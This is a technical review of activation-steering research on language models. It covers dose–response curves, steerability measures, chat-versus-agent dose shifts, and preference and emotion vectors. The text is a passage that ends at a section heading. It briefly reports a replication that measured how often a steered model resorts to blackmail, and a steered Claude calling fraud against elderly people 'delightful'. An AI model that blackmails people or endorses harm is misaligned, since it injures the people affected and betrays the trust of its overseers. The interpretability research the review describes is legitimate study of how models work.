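Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually come next. For small strengths, the theory predicts an increase of

½α² × (variance of M over next tokens, averaged over prompts).

The increase in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α because the model starts out as a perfect predictor, so its cross-entropy is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero. The increase also equals the average KL divergence from the unsteered model, so it follows the quadratic rule derived for KL in the earlier section.

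The rule is accurate only at strengths near zero. For the three tokens above, it gives an increase of 0.041 nats at a strength of 0.5, compared with an exact value of 0.047. At a strength of 2, it gives 0.66, compared with an exact value of 0.96. In the simplified model, the damage would keep growing without limit.

Normalisation prevents this in a real transformer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the residual stream after the last layer as

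h + αv + R(α),

where h is the stream at the steered layer, v is the steering vector, and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of these layers normalises its input, so R stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes. At high strengths αv dwarfs the other two terms. The final normalisation then removes its length, and the logits approach the output matrix multiplied by the normalised v. Nothing from the prompt remains in them.

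This result implies that, in a forced choice at extreme strength, the logit gap between A and B is the same for every pair of options and in both orders. Correcting for order bias would then give a preference of zero between the options and leave only a bias towards one label. The model may pick that label every time with high confidence, regardless of the options.

### What held in eleven models

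Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million weights to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, such as joy, lying and medicine, usually at a middle layer.

The predictions about cross-entropy fit the results best. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength and levelled off at high strengths. The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens was also clear. Of the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200 for a given prompt, most peaked at a lower strength, while a few kept rising. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest log-odds eventually become the most likely as strength increases. This held when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers, where later layers transform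 the vector.

The prediction that concepts follow an S-shaped curve had the weakest support. The researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the researchers' appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over a range of strengths, and the replies became incoherent before the concept appeared.

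When researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured share of evil replies rose, dipped and rose again, largely because of an error by the judge. The early replies contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Most of the early rise disappeared when the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that should not count. Without this correction, the model's response would have appeared to have two separate stages.

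### The steerability slope

Most experiments summarise the response curve with the steerability slope described earlier, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit gaps at several strengths. Tan, Chanin and colleagues introduced it in 2024, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They also found that a considerable share of prompts are "anti-steerable", meaning the vector moves their logit gap the wrong way.

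Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering vectors are unreliable in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023. The test used 36 sets of two-option questions, with one behaviour per set. One set, on short-sightedness, asks the model to choose between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at a strength of 1. The logit gap between the two options moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

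The slope of an average curve is the average of the individual slopes, so sets of prompts that respond differently can have the same steerability. A steerability of 1 could mean that every prompt has a slope of 1, or that two thirds have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of −1. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average logit gap rose by between 2.1 and 3.2, but the gap still moved in the wrong direction for between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts.

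The anti-steerable share also has a weakness, because it counts a drop of 0.01 in the logit gap the same as a drop of 3. A vector that changed the gaps at random would lower about half of them. The six least steerable behaviours had shares of around 50%, so their vectors were closer to having no consistent effect than to steering the model the wrong way.

### Predicting which behaviours respond

Braun found two properties of the activations that are associated with reliable steering, and researchers can measure both before steering. The first is how similar the activation differences are across examples. Each question used to build the vector gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. When the differences pointed in similar directions, measured by their cosine similarity with the average, the vector had larger effects and moved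 fewer prompts the wrong way.

The second property is how cleanly the two kinds of activation separate along the steering vector. The discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

divides the distance between the two averages along that line by the typical spread around them. Behaviours with a high d′ were easier to steer. When the two groups overlap, the same shift can carry one activation into the other group and leave another where it was.

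Part of the link with steerability may come from the steering vector's length. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a shorter vector. In the most steerable sets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable sets they were more than four times as long. A strength of 1 was therefore a smaller edit for the behaviours that responded least, which could by itself explain some of their low slopes. But length cannot explain why more prompts moved the wrong way, because shortening a vector does not reverse its direction.

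Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors differed greatly, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt consistently produced better ones. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector were usually hard to steer with the others. Whichever kind was used, the vectors shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test prompts. Braun concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction in the residual stream. The evidence is correlational and comes from one fairly old model, although Tan and colleagues had found that behaviours steerable in Llama 2 tended to be steerable in a Qwen model too.

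### Curves that a straight line misses

A slope also describes the response well only if the response is roughly linear over the doses tested. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found several nonlinear responses in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The model worked through 50 scenarios as an agent that could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user questions. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

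Yap made steering vectors for five traits using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the residual stream as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each trait, Yap trained a linear classifier on these features to distinguish prompts that call for the trait from prompts that discourage it, then translated the classifier's weights back into the residual stream to get the steering vector. The table shows the average number of tool calls per scenario, not counting questions to the user. The figure in brackets is the share of scenarios with no tool call of any kind, which Yap uses as a rough sign of incoherent output.

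| Strength | Autonomy | Tool use | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | not tested | not tested |

For autonomy and deference, Yap describes an inverted U-shape, in which the effect grows with strength and then collapses. A straight line fitted to the autonomy figures for strengths 0 to 3 has a slope of about +0.6 calls per unit of strength. Including strength 5 changes the slope to −0.04, which would suggest that the vector has no effect. Results at low strengths can also mislead. At a strength of 1, the autonomy vector raised the number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 1.46 per scenario, though this difference could be due to chance. At a strength of 2, the number fell to 0.12.

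The second pattern is in tool use, where Yap describes a phase transition. The share of scenarios without any tool call rose to 58% and then dropped to 26% at a strength of 3, where the model entered a new mode and 88% of its calls were web searches. The evidence for a jump depends on the measure, though. The average number of calls a little more than doubled at each step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00, which is close to a smooth exponential curve. Yap also plots Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average by the spread between scenarios. It fell from 0.63 to 0.39 between strengths 2 and 3 because the spread grew even faster than the average. So the average rises throughout, while the share without tool calls and Cohen's d both rise and then fall. Four strengths are too few to locate a threshold on any of these measures.

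The vectors for persistence and risk calibration showed the third pattern, suppression, in which the model asked the user fewer questions but took hardly any other action instead. All five vectors had this effect at high enough strength, even the one for deference. Any large disturbance may therefore make this model ask fewer questions, and Yap compares the vectors only with the unsteered model, not with random vectors of the same size. The rise in other tool calls is better evidence that a vector's direction matters.

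At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream, and the model still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios. The deference vector was smaller relative to the residual stream at its layer, at 10.2 times the typical size, but it ended all tool calls.

The curve also depends on which tokens are steered. When Yap applied the autonomy vector to every token at a strength of 2, the model made 2.10 calls per scenario. It made 1.16 with only the prompt steered and 0.32 with only the reply steered, which is almost the same as without steering. This model seems to choose between asking and acting while it reads the prompt. Three quarters of its layers pass information along in a running summary instead of using standard attention, so the result may not hold for ordinary transformers.

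### From chat to agents

Developers usually choose a steering strength by testing it in chat, but they may then use the model as an agent. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared response curves in the two settings. The agent prompt surrounded the chat task with instructions to reason step by step and call tools, which were dummies with fixed replies. The results below come from the experiments in which the vector steers the model toward declining the user's request. The response is the share of about 200 prompts on which the model declined in coherent text.

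For each setting, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve with four parameters: the two plateaus, the steepness and the midpoint dose (EC50). The difference between the two midpoints measures how far the curve moves along the dose axis.

| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Difference (95% interval) | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 0.63 |
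| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 0.62 |

Llama needed a steering strength about a fifth higher as an agent than in chat. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed well over a third less as agents, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference. The raw differences can't be compared between models because each model has its own unit of strength. The ratio of agent strength to chat strength is almost identical for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, although Gemma's raw difference is 72 times as large.

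Pinto generated the replies at temperature zero, and each was scored as either showing the behaviour or not. The smooth curve therefore shows only how the dose needed to switch the reply varies across prompts, and EC50 is roughly the dose at which half of the prompts have switched. The curve can't show whether the residual stream has the flat regions and sharp borders described earlier.

### One model, more sensitive and less sensitive

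Earlier work on the same question used a simpler measure, the effect of steering on the agent divided by its effect in chat at a single dose. A ratio above 1 suggests that agents are more sensitive than chat, and a ratio below 1 suggests that they are less sensitive. The ratio depends on the dose chosen, which two idealised curves can illustrate. They have the same plateau and steepness but use the two midpoints (EC50) of Qwen2.5-7B, and the effect at dose d is 1/(1 + (EC50/d)⁴).

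| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect as agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 5.3% | 6.3 |
| 20.6 | 13% | 50% | 3.8 |
| 33 | 50% | 87% | 1.7 |
| 60 | 92% | 99% | 1.1 |

The difference between the midpoints is −12.4 throughout. The ratio falls from 6.3 to 1.1 only because both curves approach the same ceiling. The ratio is also very noisy at low doses, because it divides one small number by another.

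In the real data, Pinto found that the ratio crossed 1 for all three models, so each was more sensitive as an agent at one dose and less sensitive at another. The ratios ranged from 10.05 to 0.835 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 2.01 to 0.905 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 0.067 to 1.108 for Llama. The ratio can also be close to 1 even when there is a difference. It was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 53, although the midpoints of these two models had moved in opposite directions.

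Averaging over doses does not remove the problem. When Pinto divided the areas under Llama's two curves, the ratio was 0.966, but at the highest dose it was 1.108, and both intervals exclude 1. Both versions of the ratio come from the same earlier paper, and here they lead to opposite conclusions from the same replies. Similarly, a lower steerability slope over a fixed range of strengths can mean that the vector achieves less in total, or that it achieves as much at a higher dose.

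EC50 also misses part of the difference between the agent and chat curves. In Llama, the horizontal distance between them was 1.25 where the response had completed 10% of its rise and 0.78 at 90%, so the agent curve is not simply the chat curve moved sideways. Fitting other kinds of S-shaped curve changed the estimated difference by a factor of up to three, but not its sign. Pinto therefore claims to know only the direction of each shift.

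### Explanations and predictions that failed

The most obvious explanation for the shifts, the vector's size relative to the residual stream, does not fit Llama's results. Llama needed a higher dose with the agent prompt than with the chat prompt, even though its residual stream was about 11% shorter, which made the same vector a relatively larger edit and should have lowered the dose. A unit of strength also moved Llama's stream 19% further in the agent setting, which should have lowered the dose too. Correcting for this extra movement would more than double the shift, from 1.01 to 2.14.

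Pinto also tried to forecast the shift from measurements made before steering. The forecast ranked the models perfectly, first in a set of four and then in a set of five, but a perfect ranking of so few models is weak evidence. For Gemma, the next model, Pinto predicted in advance that the midpoint would rise, and by more than Llama's after adjusting for scale, but it fell by 886.

Pinto had predicted that the ratio of effects would be impossible to calculate for some models, but it could be calculated for all of them with a wide enough range of doses. EC50 was supposed to work even when the ratio fails because the response has hit its ceiling, but no such case occurred.

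The chat prompt included an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so some of the shift between chat and agent could come from that instruction rather than the agent format. A planned experiment that would have edited the format directly was never run. The measure of the trait also remained correlated with reply length, despite an attempt to control for it.

Llama is the only model whose midpoint clearly rose. But when Pinto left out the highest doses, where measurements become unreliable, Llama's shift was 1.35 with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. This leaves little evidence that steering can require a higher dose in agents. Two models with narrow intervals provide stronger evidence that the required dose can fall.

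### Controls for a response curve

A large enough push in any direction changes a model's behaviour, so a response curve should be compared at every dose with the effect of random vectors of the same length. Pinto used at least five random vectors for each curve, mainly to decide which curves to trust, and did not subtract their effect when calculating the published midpoints. Subtracting their average effect left the conclusion for Qwen2.5-3B unchanged, but subtracting the largest random effect at each dose changed the model's shift from −0.2 to +1.7, with an interval that excludes zero. Pinto considers the second correction too harsh, because the largest of five noisy measurements overstates the typical effect of a random vector. Still, a small shift can depend on how a researcher corrects for random effects.

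The curve also has to stop before the dose at which the model's text breaks down. When OLMo-2-7B acted as an agent, nearly all of its coherent replies showed the induced trait at a dose of 30. At 43, practically none did, and only 1% of its replies were coherent. The fitting procedure treated this collapse as part of the response and placed the midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat. This rise of 20.4 would have been by far the largest relative to the dose in chat. However, the measured curve first crossed the halfway level at a dose 3.6 lower for the agent than in chat. Pinto accepted neither number and drew no conclusion from this pair of curves.

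The theory gives a reason to expect such a limit, because at high strength the vector overwhelms the prompt's effect on the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest strength at which the output is still varied and still depends on the prompt. Below that strength, a developer can look for the one that makes the concept most likely without raising cross-entropy beyond a chosen amount. They also recommend adapting the strength to each prompt, because the position of the curve differs between prompts.

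Finally, the doses must lie on both sides of the midpoint. Suppose one curve has a plateau of 100% and a midpoint of 20, and another has a plateau of 50% and a midpoint of 16.8, both with the steepness used above. At a dose of 10 they give 5.9% and 5.6%, too close for any experiment with 200 prompts to tell apart, but at a dose of 40 they give 94% and 48%. Experimenters who test only low doses therefore can't distinguish a vector with a low plateau from one that needs a higher dose. If they test only doses near the plateau, they can estimate its height but not the midpoint.

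Pinto therefore required at least five doses, with the highest at least four times the lowest, and a midpoint inside that range in both settings. An earlier project on chat and agents had produced 25 pairs of response curves, and only one pair met these requirements.

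## Choices under steering along preference and emotion directions

Most of the response curves in the previous section measure free text or tool calls. In two 2026 studies, researchers instead steered a model while it chose between things it might do. Gilg and colleagues used a vector fitted to the model's earlier choices, and Sofroniew and colleagues used vectors for emotions such as bliss and hostility.

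### A vector fitted to task choices

Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it complete whichever it picked. The pool of 6,000 tasks included everyday user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices they fitted one utility per task. They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's turn. On these recordings they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the stream's entries:

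predicted utility = w·h + b.

The list of weights, w, is the preference vector. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 on new tasks, and at 0.834 on new tasks whose topics were absent from training. A similar probe on a text-embedding model, which mainly represents what a text is about, predicted the utilities less accurately.

They steered the model to test whether it uses this direction when it chooses, since good predictions alone don't show that. At layer 23, they added the vector on the steered task's tokens and subtracted it on the other task's tokens, at a relative length of c. They ran 150 pairs in both orders and steered the task in each position in turn, for 600 trials at each value of c. The share of replies that chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. The share shifted about as much for pairs of one harmful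 and one benign task as for the other pairs, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

The experiment's design determines part of the curve's shape. Steering task A with +c is the same edit as steering task B with −c, so the share at −c must equal 1 minus the share at +c. The curve therefore passes through one half at zero whatever the model prefers, and its two ends are not independent results. Gilg and colleagues chose the endpoint of 0.06 after seeing the results. In a later sweep, replies became less coherent beyond that point, with about 90% still passing a coherence check at 0.10.

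When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of the two tasks, the total swing in the model's choices was about half as large. For pairs of benign tasks, almost all of the swing came from negative doses. A strong enough negative dose made the model avoid the steered task every time, while a positive dose made it choose that task only slightly more than half the time. For pairs that included a harmful task, positive and negative doses worked about equally well. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most benign tasks highly and has little room to value them more.

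### From the curve to a slope

Over the whole range, the average slope is (0.99 − 0.01)/0.12, or about 8.2 per unit of c, so an edit of 1% of the stream's length moves the share by about 8 percentage points on average.

The slope in the middle must be higher, because the curve flattens at both ends. If the curve is logistic, it has the form

P = 1/(1 + exp(−kc)),

and reaching 0.99 at c = 0.06 requires k = ln(99)/0.06, or about 77. The slope at the midpoint is k/4, or about 19, and at c = 0.06 it has fallen to 0.8. The estimate of 19 is sensitive to the last percentage point at the ends. A final share of 0.98 would give a peak slope of 16, and one of 0.995 would give 22. All of these figures are averages over 150 pairs, which can hide abrupt switches on single pairs.

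The sensitivity also depends on where and how the researcher applies the vector. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same project, used a probe from layer 31 of the same model. It tested 300 pairs on which the model had no firm preference, which should have been easy to move. A 3% dose shifted the choice by only about 17 percentage points, whereas the logistic curve for layer 23 gives a shift of 41 points from zero to the same dose. A reader who saw only the earlier result would have concluded that Gemma's choices respond weakly to such edits.

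### How fine a grid a jump requires

Whether the curve from layer 23 could hide a jump depends partly on sampling error. Near the midpoint, a share measured in 600 independent trials has a standard error of √(0.25/600), or 2.0 percentage points. The difference between the shares at two doses has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Dividing that error by the distance between the doses gives the standard error of the slope.

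| Distance between doses | Doses from −0.06 to +0.06 | Rise of the logistic curve at its midpoint | Standard error of the rise | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13 | 18.9 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 9.5 points | 2.9 points | 5.8 |
| 0.002 | 61 | 3.8 points | 2.9 points | 14 |
| 0.001 | 121 | 1.9 points | 2.9 points | 29 |

A researcher can measure the peak slope of 19 fairly well with doses 0.01 apart. If the doses are only 0.001 apart, the error is larger than the slope, and two neighbouring points could easily give a slope of 50 or −10.

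A coarse grid has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a sudden jump. Suppose the share jumps by 20 points at some dose near the middle. On a grid of 0.01, the smooth curve already rises by 19 points between neighbouring doses, so the jump would be undetectable. On a grid of 0.001, the smooth curve rises by only 2 points. A 20-point jump would exceed that by about six standard errors, but a 5-point jump would exceed it by only one.

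The finer grid also has 120 gaps between doses, and some will look steep by chance, so a researcher should require a difference of about 3.5 standard errors before calling a gap a jump. For a jump of 5 points, that takes about 6,400 trials at each dose, or roughly 770,000 in all. To claim a jump, a researcher therefore needs doses so close together that the smooth curve hardly rises between them, and enough trials that the noise is small compared with the jump. For an open-weight model, reading the logit gap for each pair at each dose takes less computation and removes the sampling error.

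These calculations assume independent trials, but the 600 trials come from 150 pairs with four trials each. Some pairs respond to steering more readily than others, so trials on the same pair tend to agree. If the correlation between trials on the same pair is ρ, the variance of the share grows by a factor of 1 + 3ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of a slope between doses 0.01 apart rises from 2.9 to 4.6, and at ρ = 1 it reaches 5.8. When trials are assumed independent, running more of them on the same pairs shrinks the error bars as much as adding new pairs would. Gilg and colleagues treat each trial as independent in the intervals they report.

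Their design steers each task in a pair in turn, which cancels the model's initial preference between the two, and uses the same pairs at every dose, which removes some of the noise from comparisons between doses. But this only helps estimate the slope for those 150 pairs. If the model's choice happens to switch at nearly the same dose in several of them, the average jumps, and testing new pairs is the only way to tell whether the jump is typical of the model.

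### Where the vector predicts and where it steers

The probe predicts utilities best at layer 32, but steering works best at layer 23 and has a strong effect only between layers 17 and 26. To find out why, Gilg and colleagues copied the residual stream at the end-of-turn token from a run with the tasks in one order and pasted it into a run with the order reversed. This flipped the choice in more than half of cases at layers 28 to 34, but had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onwards.

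These results fit a sequence in which the model evaluates each task on that task's own tokens, collects the result at the end-of-turn token, and finishes reading it from there by layer 35. Steering on the task tokens would then affect the choice only if it happens before the result is collected. The probe can still detect the preference in later layers, where changing it no longer affects the choice.

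The token seems to hold two kinds of information. Pasting its activations between matching prompts, at all layers at once, flipped about 84% of choices. About 31% still flipped when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so part of the information is a position, such as "the second task", whatever that task is.

In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities even better than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.943, but steering moved the choice by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Doses up to 40 times larger did not help. The test covered only ten pairs and six layers, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, a type on which steering along a single direction tends to work less well.

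Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B. The model played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 to score points, and the prompt attached pleasure to choosing 2 or pain to choosing 3. A linear classifier could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first or second layer, which is unsurprising because the words alone revealed much of the answer. But steering along the pain–pleasure direction changed the difference between the logits for 2 and 3 mainly at the later sites they tested, most of all in the attention output of layer 14. They examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, so a later layer may be even more effective.

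### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion vectors from stories rather than from choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, each about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the residual stream over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed directions that also vary in neutral text.

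The researchers measured the model's preferences by listing 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone commit fraud, and asking which of two it would prefer. There were 4,032 pairs, counting both orders. The option whose letter had the higher logit won, and the researchers used the results to give each activity an Elo rating. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

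They then steered on the tokens of 32 activities, left the other 32 alone, and reran all the comparisons. The vectors had a strength of 0.5 on the same scale, more than eight times the largest strength in the Gemma curve. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303.

The 212-point gain with "blissful" turns a win rate of 0.50 into 1/(1 + 10^(−212/400)), or about 0.77, against an opponent whose rating stays the same. The 303-point loss with "hostile" turns it into about 0.15. The true change was probably larger. The 64 original ratings average exactly 1,500, as they would if each winner gained the points its opponent lost. Under that rule, the untouched activities must have lost 212 points on average while the steered ones gained 212, so the gap between the groups moved by 424. If a steered and an untouched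 activity started with equal ratings, the steered one would then win about 0.92 of the time with "blissful" and 0.03 with "hostile". Only the higher logit counted in each pairing, so these rates describe how often an activity wins across many pairings, not its odds within any one.

Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences before steering. This compares different vectors at the same strength, so it doesn't show how the effect changes as one vector's strength increases. Steering at a strength of 0.5 gives one point on a vector's response curve, and the unsteered model gives another. Those two points could lie on a straight line, an S-curve with its midpoint (EC50) at 0.1, a sudden step at 0.4, or a curve that peaks at 0.3 and falls back. The rating change was plotted against strength only for "blissful"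 and "hostile".

As in Gemma, the vectors predicted preferences about equally well across layers but had a strong steering effect only in the middle ones.

### Replications on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the Claude experiment on the original model, so several have tried it on open-weight ones. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong (2026) repeated the preference test on Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors again predicted preferences, with correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile", but the steering result did not replicate. Steering with "content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7, or win rates of 49.3% and 50.1%. These effects were tiny and had the wrong sign, though they were consistent, with a correlation of −0.962 across 35 vectors.

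Hong attributes the reversed sign to safety training. Steering with positive vectors raised the model's preference for helpful activities but lowered its preference for unsafe and unpleasant ones by more. An earlier, smaller run on the same model had given a correlation of +0.868, with the expected sign for all ten vectors tested. Because the result reversed when Hong enlarged the experiment, it neither confirms nor refutes the finding in Claude.

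Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's small logit gaps. The scoring may also contribute, because Hong converted each logit gap into a win probability. A narrow preference therefore counted as little more than a draw, while Sofroniew and colleagues counted it as a full win. As a result, rating changes in the two studies are in different units.

Two other replications examined how models arrange emotions internally but don't report steering a choice between activities. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted the 171 emotion vectors from Gemma-2-27B before any chat training. Their main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models. *Gemotions*,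 a replication on Gemma 4 31B, did steer the model, but only in a test of whether it resorts to blackmail. The blackmail rate ranged from 82% to 91% across conditions, with 100 trials in each, and chance could nearly explain that spread.

The best evidence from open models comes from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), which uses a different design. A model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and describes them. Valence is how good or bad something is, and the steering vector is derived by contrasting passages about positive and negative states. Berg and Kaiser applied the vector only during the turns about one zone. They then switched it off, asked the model which zone it would continue in, and measured the gap between the log probabilities of the two names.

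Steering could influence this choice by making the descriptions more cheerful. To control for this, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering, and the vector was applied only while the model reread the turns about one zone. The text was therefore identical in every condition. Only the KV cache differed, which stores the results of earlier computation that attention uses when the model writes its next token. The choice still shifted in proportion to the steering strength, and random vectors had much smaller effects. This held in five of seven open models but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B, the model in which the preference vector works so well.

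### From smooth steering to encoded preference

A smooth shift in choices under steering is weak evidence of what the steering direction represents, including whether it encodes preference. To check their code, Bianco and Shiller also steered along the difference between the output weights for "2" and "3". Near the output, this raises the gap between the two digits' logits by simple arithmetic in any model, whatever it prefers.

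Evidence besides the curve also supports the view that the preference vector represents how much the model favours a task. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on prompts with a single task, so it could not learn a bias towards the label A or B. The probe predicts choices on unfamiliar topics, and its score for a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes. For example, adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and on such targeted tasks the changes in score and in choice correlated at about 0.95. Adding the vector to a task's tokens also makes the model pick that task. A representation of preference should have all these properties, but other kinds of representation could share some of them.

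The vector may represent valence in general. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, although nobody trained it to. In Claude, how well an emotion vector predicted preferences depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is (correlation 0.76). In the zone experiment, the effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit, and steering changed the model's predictions of a third person's choice just as much. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the induced state as a property of the zone, not as a record of its own experience.

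If valence means how pleasant a text is for people in general, it should not depend on the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues tested this with a prompt that makes Gemma play an evil character. The probe scored replies to harmful requests 4.52 points below replies to matched benign ones when Gemma played the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them when it played the evil character. With a probe on the text-embedding model, the difference did not change sign. This suggests that the score in Gemma reflects an evaluation relative to the current character, which is closer to a preference. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when they read the score at the end of the model's reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's turn in both models, the difference only shrank.

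In the OLMo-2-32B family, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice in the base model and a small effect after the first stage of chat training. The effect emerged mostly during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Hollowell's base model already represents valence, so training may connect an existing representation to choice instead of creating a separate one for preference.

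Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering under six prompts that each gave the model a character: an AI that believes it has experiences, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the evil character. The share choosing the steered task went from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average, and the swing for individual characters ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. The average slope was 7.5, almost the same as without a character. The evil character's choices suggest that the vector doesn't only make the model comply more with the character in the prompt. If it did only that, a positive dose should push the evil character towards the harmful task in every pair, but the character chose the benign task when that was the one steered upwards.

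This rules out a general increase in compliance but not a more local effect. A vector that marked a task as the one the model is supposed to do would produce the same choices, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out. Their free-text tests also leave some doubt. A dose of 0.03 raised the evil character's rated evilness from 3.1 to 4.9, while the default assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale, so the vector strengthens whichever character is active as well as moving choices between tasks.

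The vector might also work by changing how the model interprets an option. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe the activities while they steered it. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the main experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Part of the change in ratings may therefore occur because the model is choosing between activities other than those in the prompt. The steering strength that causes such damage varies between models. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), which steered 25 open models along a direction for pain, some models' output collapsed at a coefficient of 1 and others' only at 2 or 3.

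Damage is a less likely explanation for the Gemma result, where the doses were far smaller and random vectors of equal length had no effect. The one-sided results on benign pairs do look like damage, since negative doses made the model choose a task less often and positive doses hardly made it choose the task more. But positive doses worked well on pairs with a harmful task, and damage alone would not make an option more attractive. The vector might, however, make a harmful task look harmless to the model. Asking Gemma to describe each task under steering, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude, would test this.

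A steering vector can also change the strength of a model's preferences without reversing them. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models that favour one order of paired words, such as "men and women" over "women and men". Steering mainly strengthened or weakened the model's existing preference. In languages where the favoured order already had a probability near 1, steering had almost no visible effect, although the logits could still have shifted a lot because the softmax curve is flat there. The preference vector in Gemma does more, since it reverses choices on nearly every pair.

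Another result counts against treating the vector as Gemma's preference itself. In the earlier write-up, steering on a task's tokens did not noticeably change the rating the model gave that task, though steering at the token that opens the reply did. A representation of how much the model likes a task should affect both ratings and choices, but that test used layer 31, where steering on task tokens has little effect on choices either.

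Gilg and colleagues also deleted the stream's component along the preference vector at every token and repeated the choices. Between 98% and 99% stayed the same, even when they deleted it at layer 23. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% the same. So although adding the vector is enough to change a choice, the model does not need it to make its usual choices. Other directions must carry enough information for those. Gilg and colleagues claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one.

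## How choices move during fine-tuning

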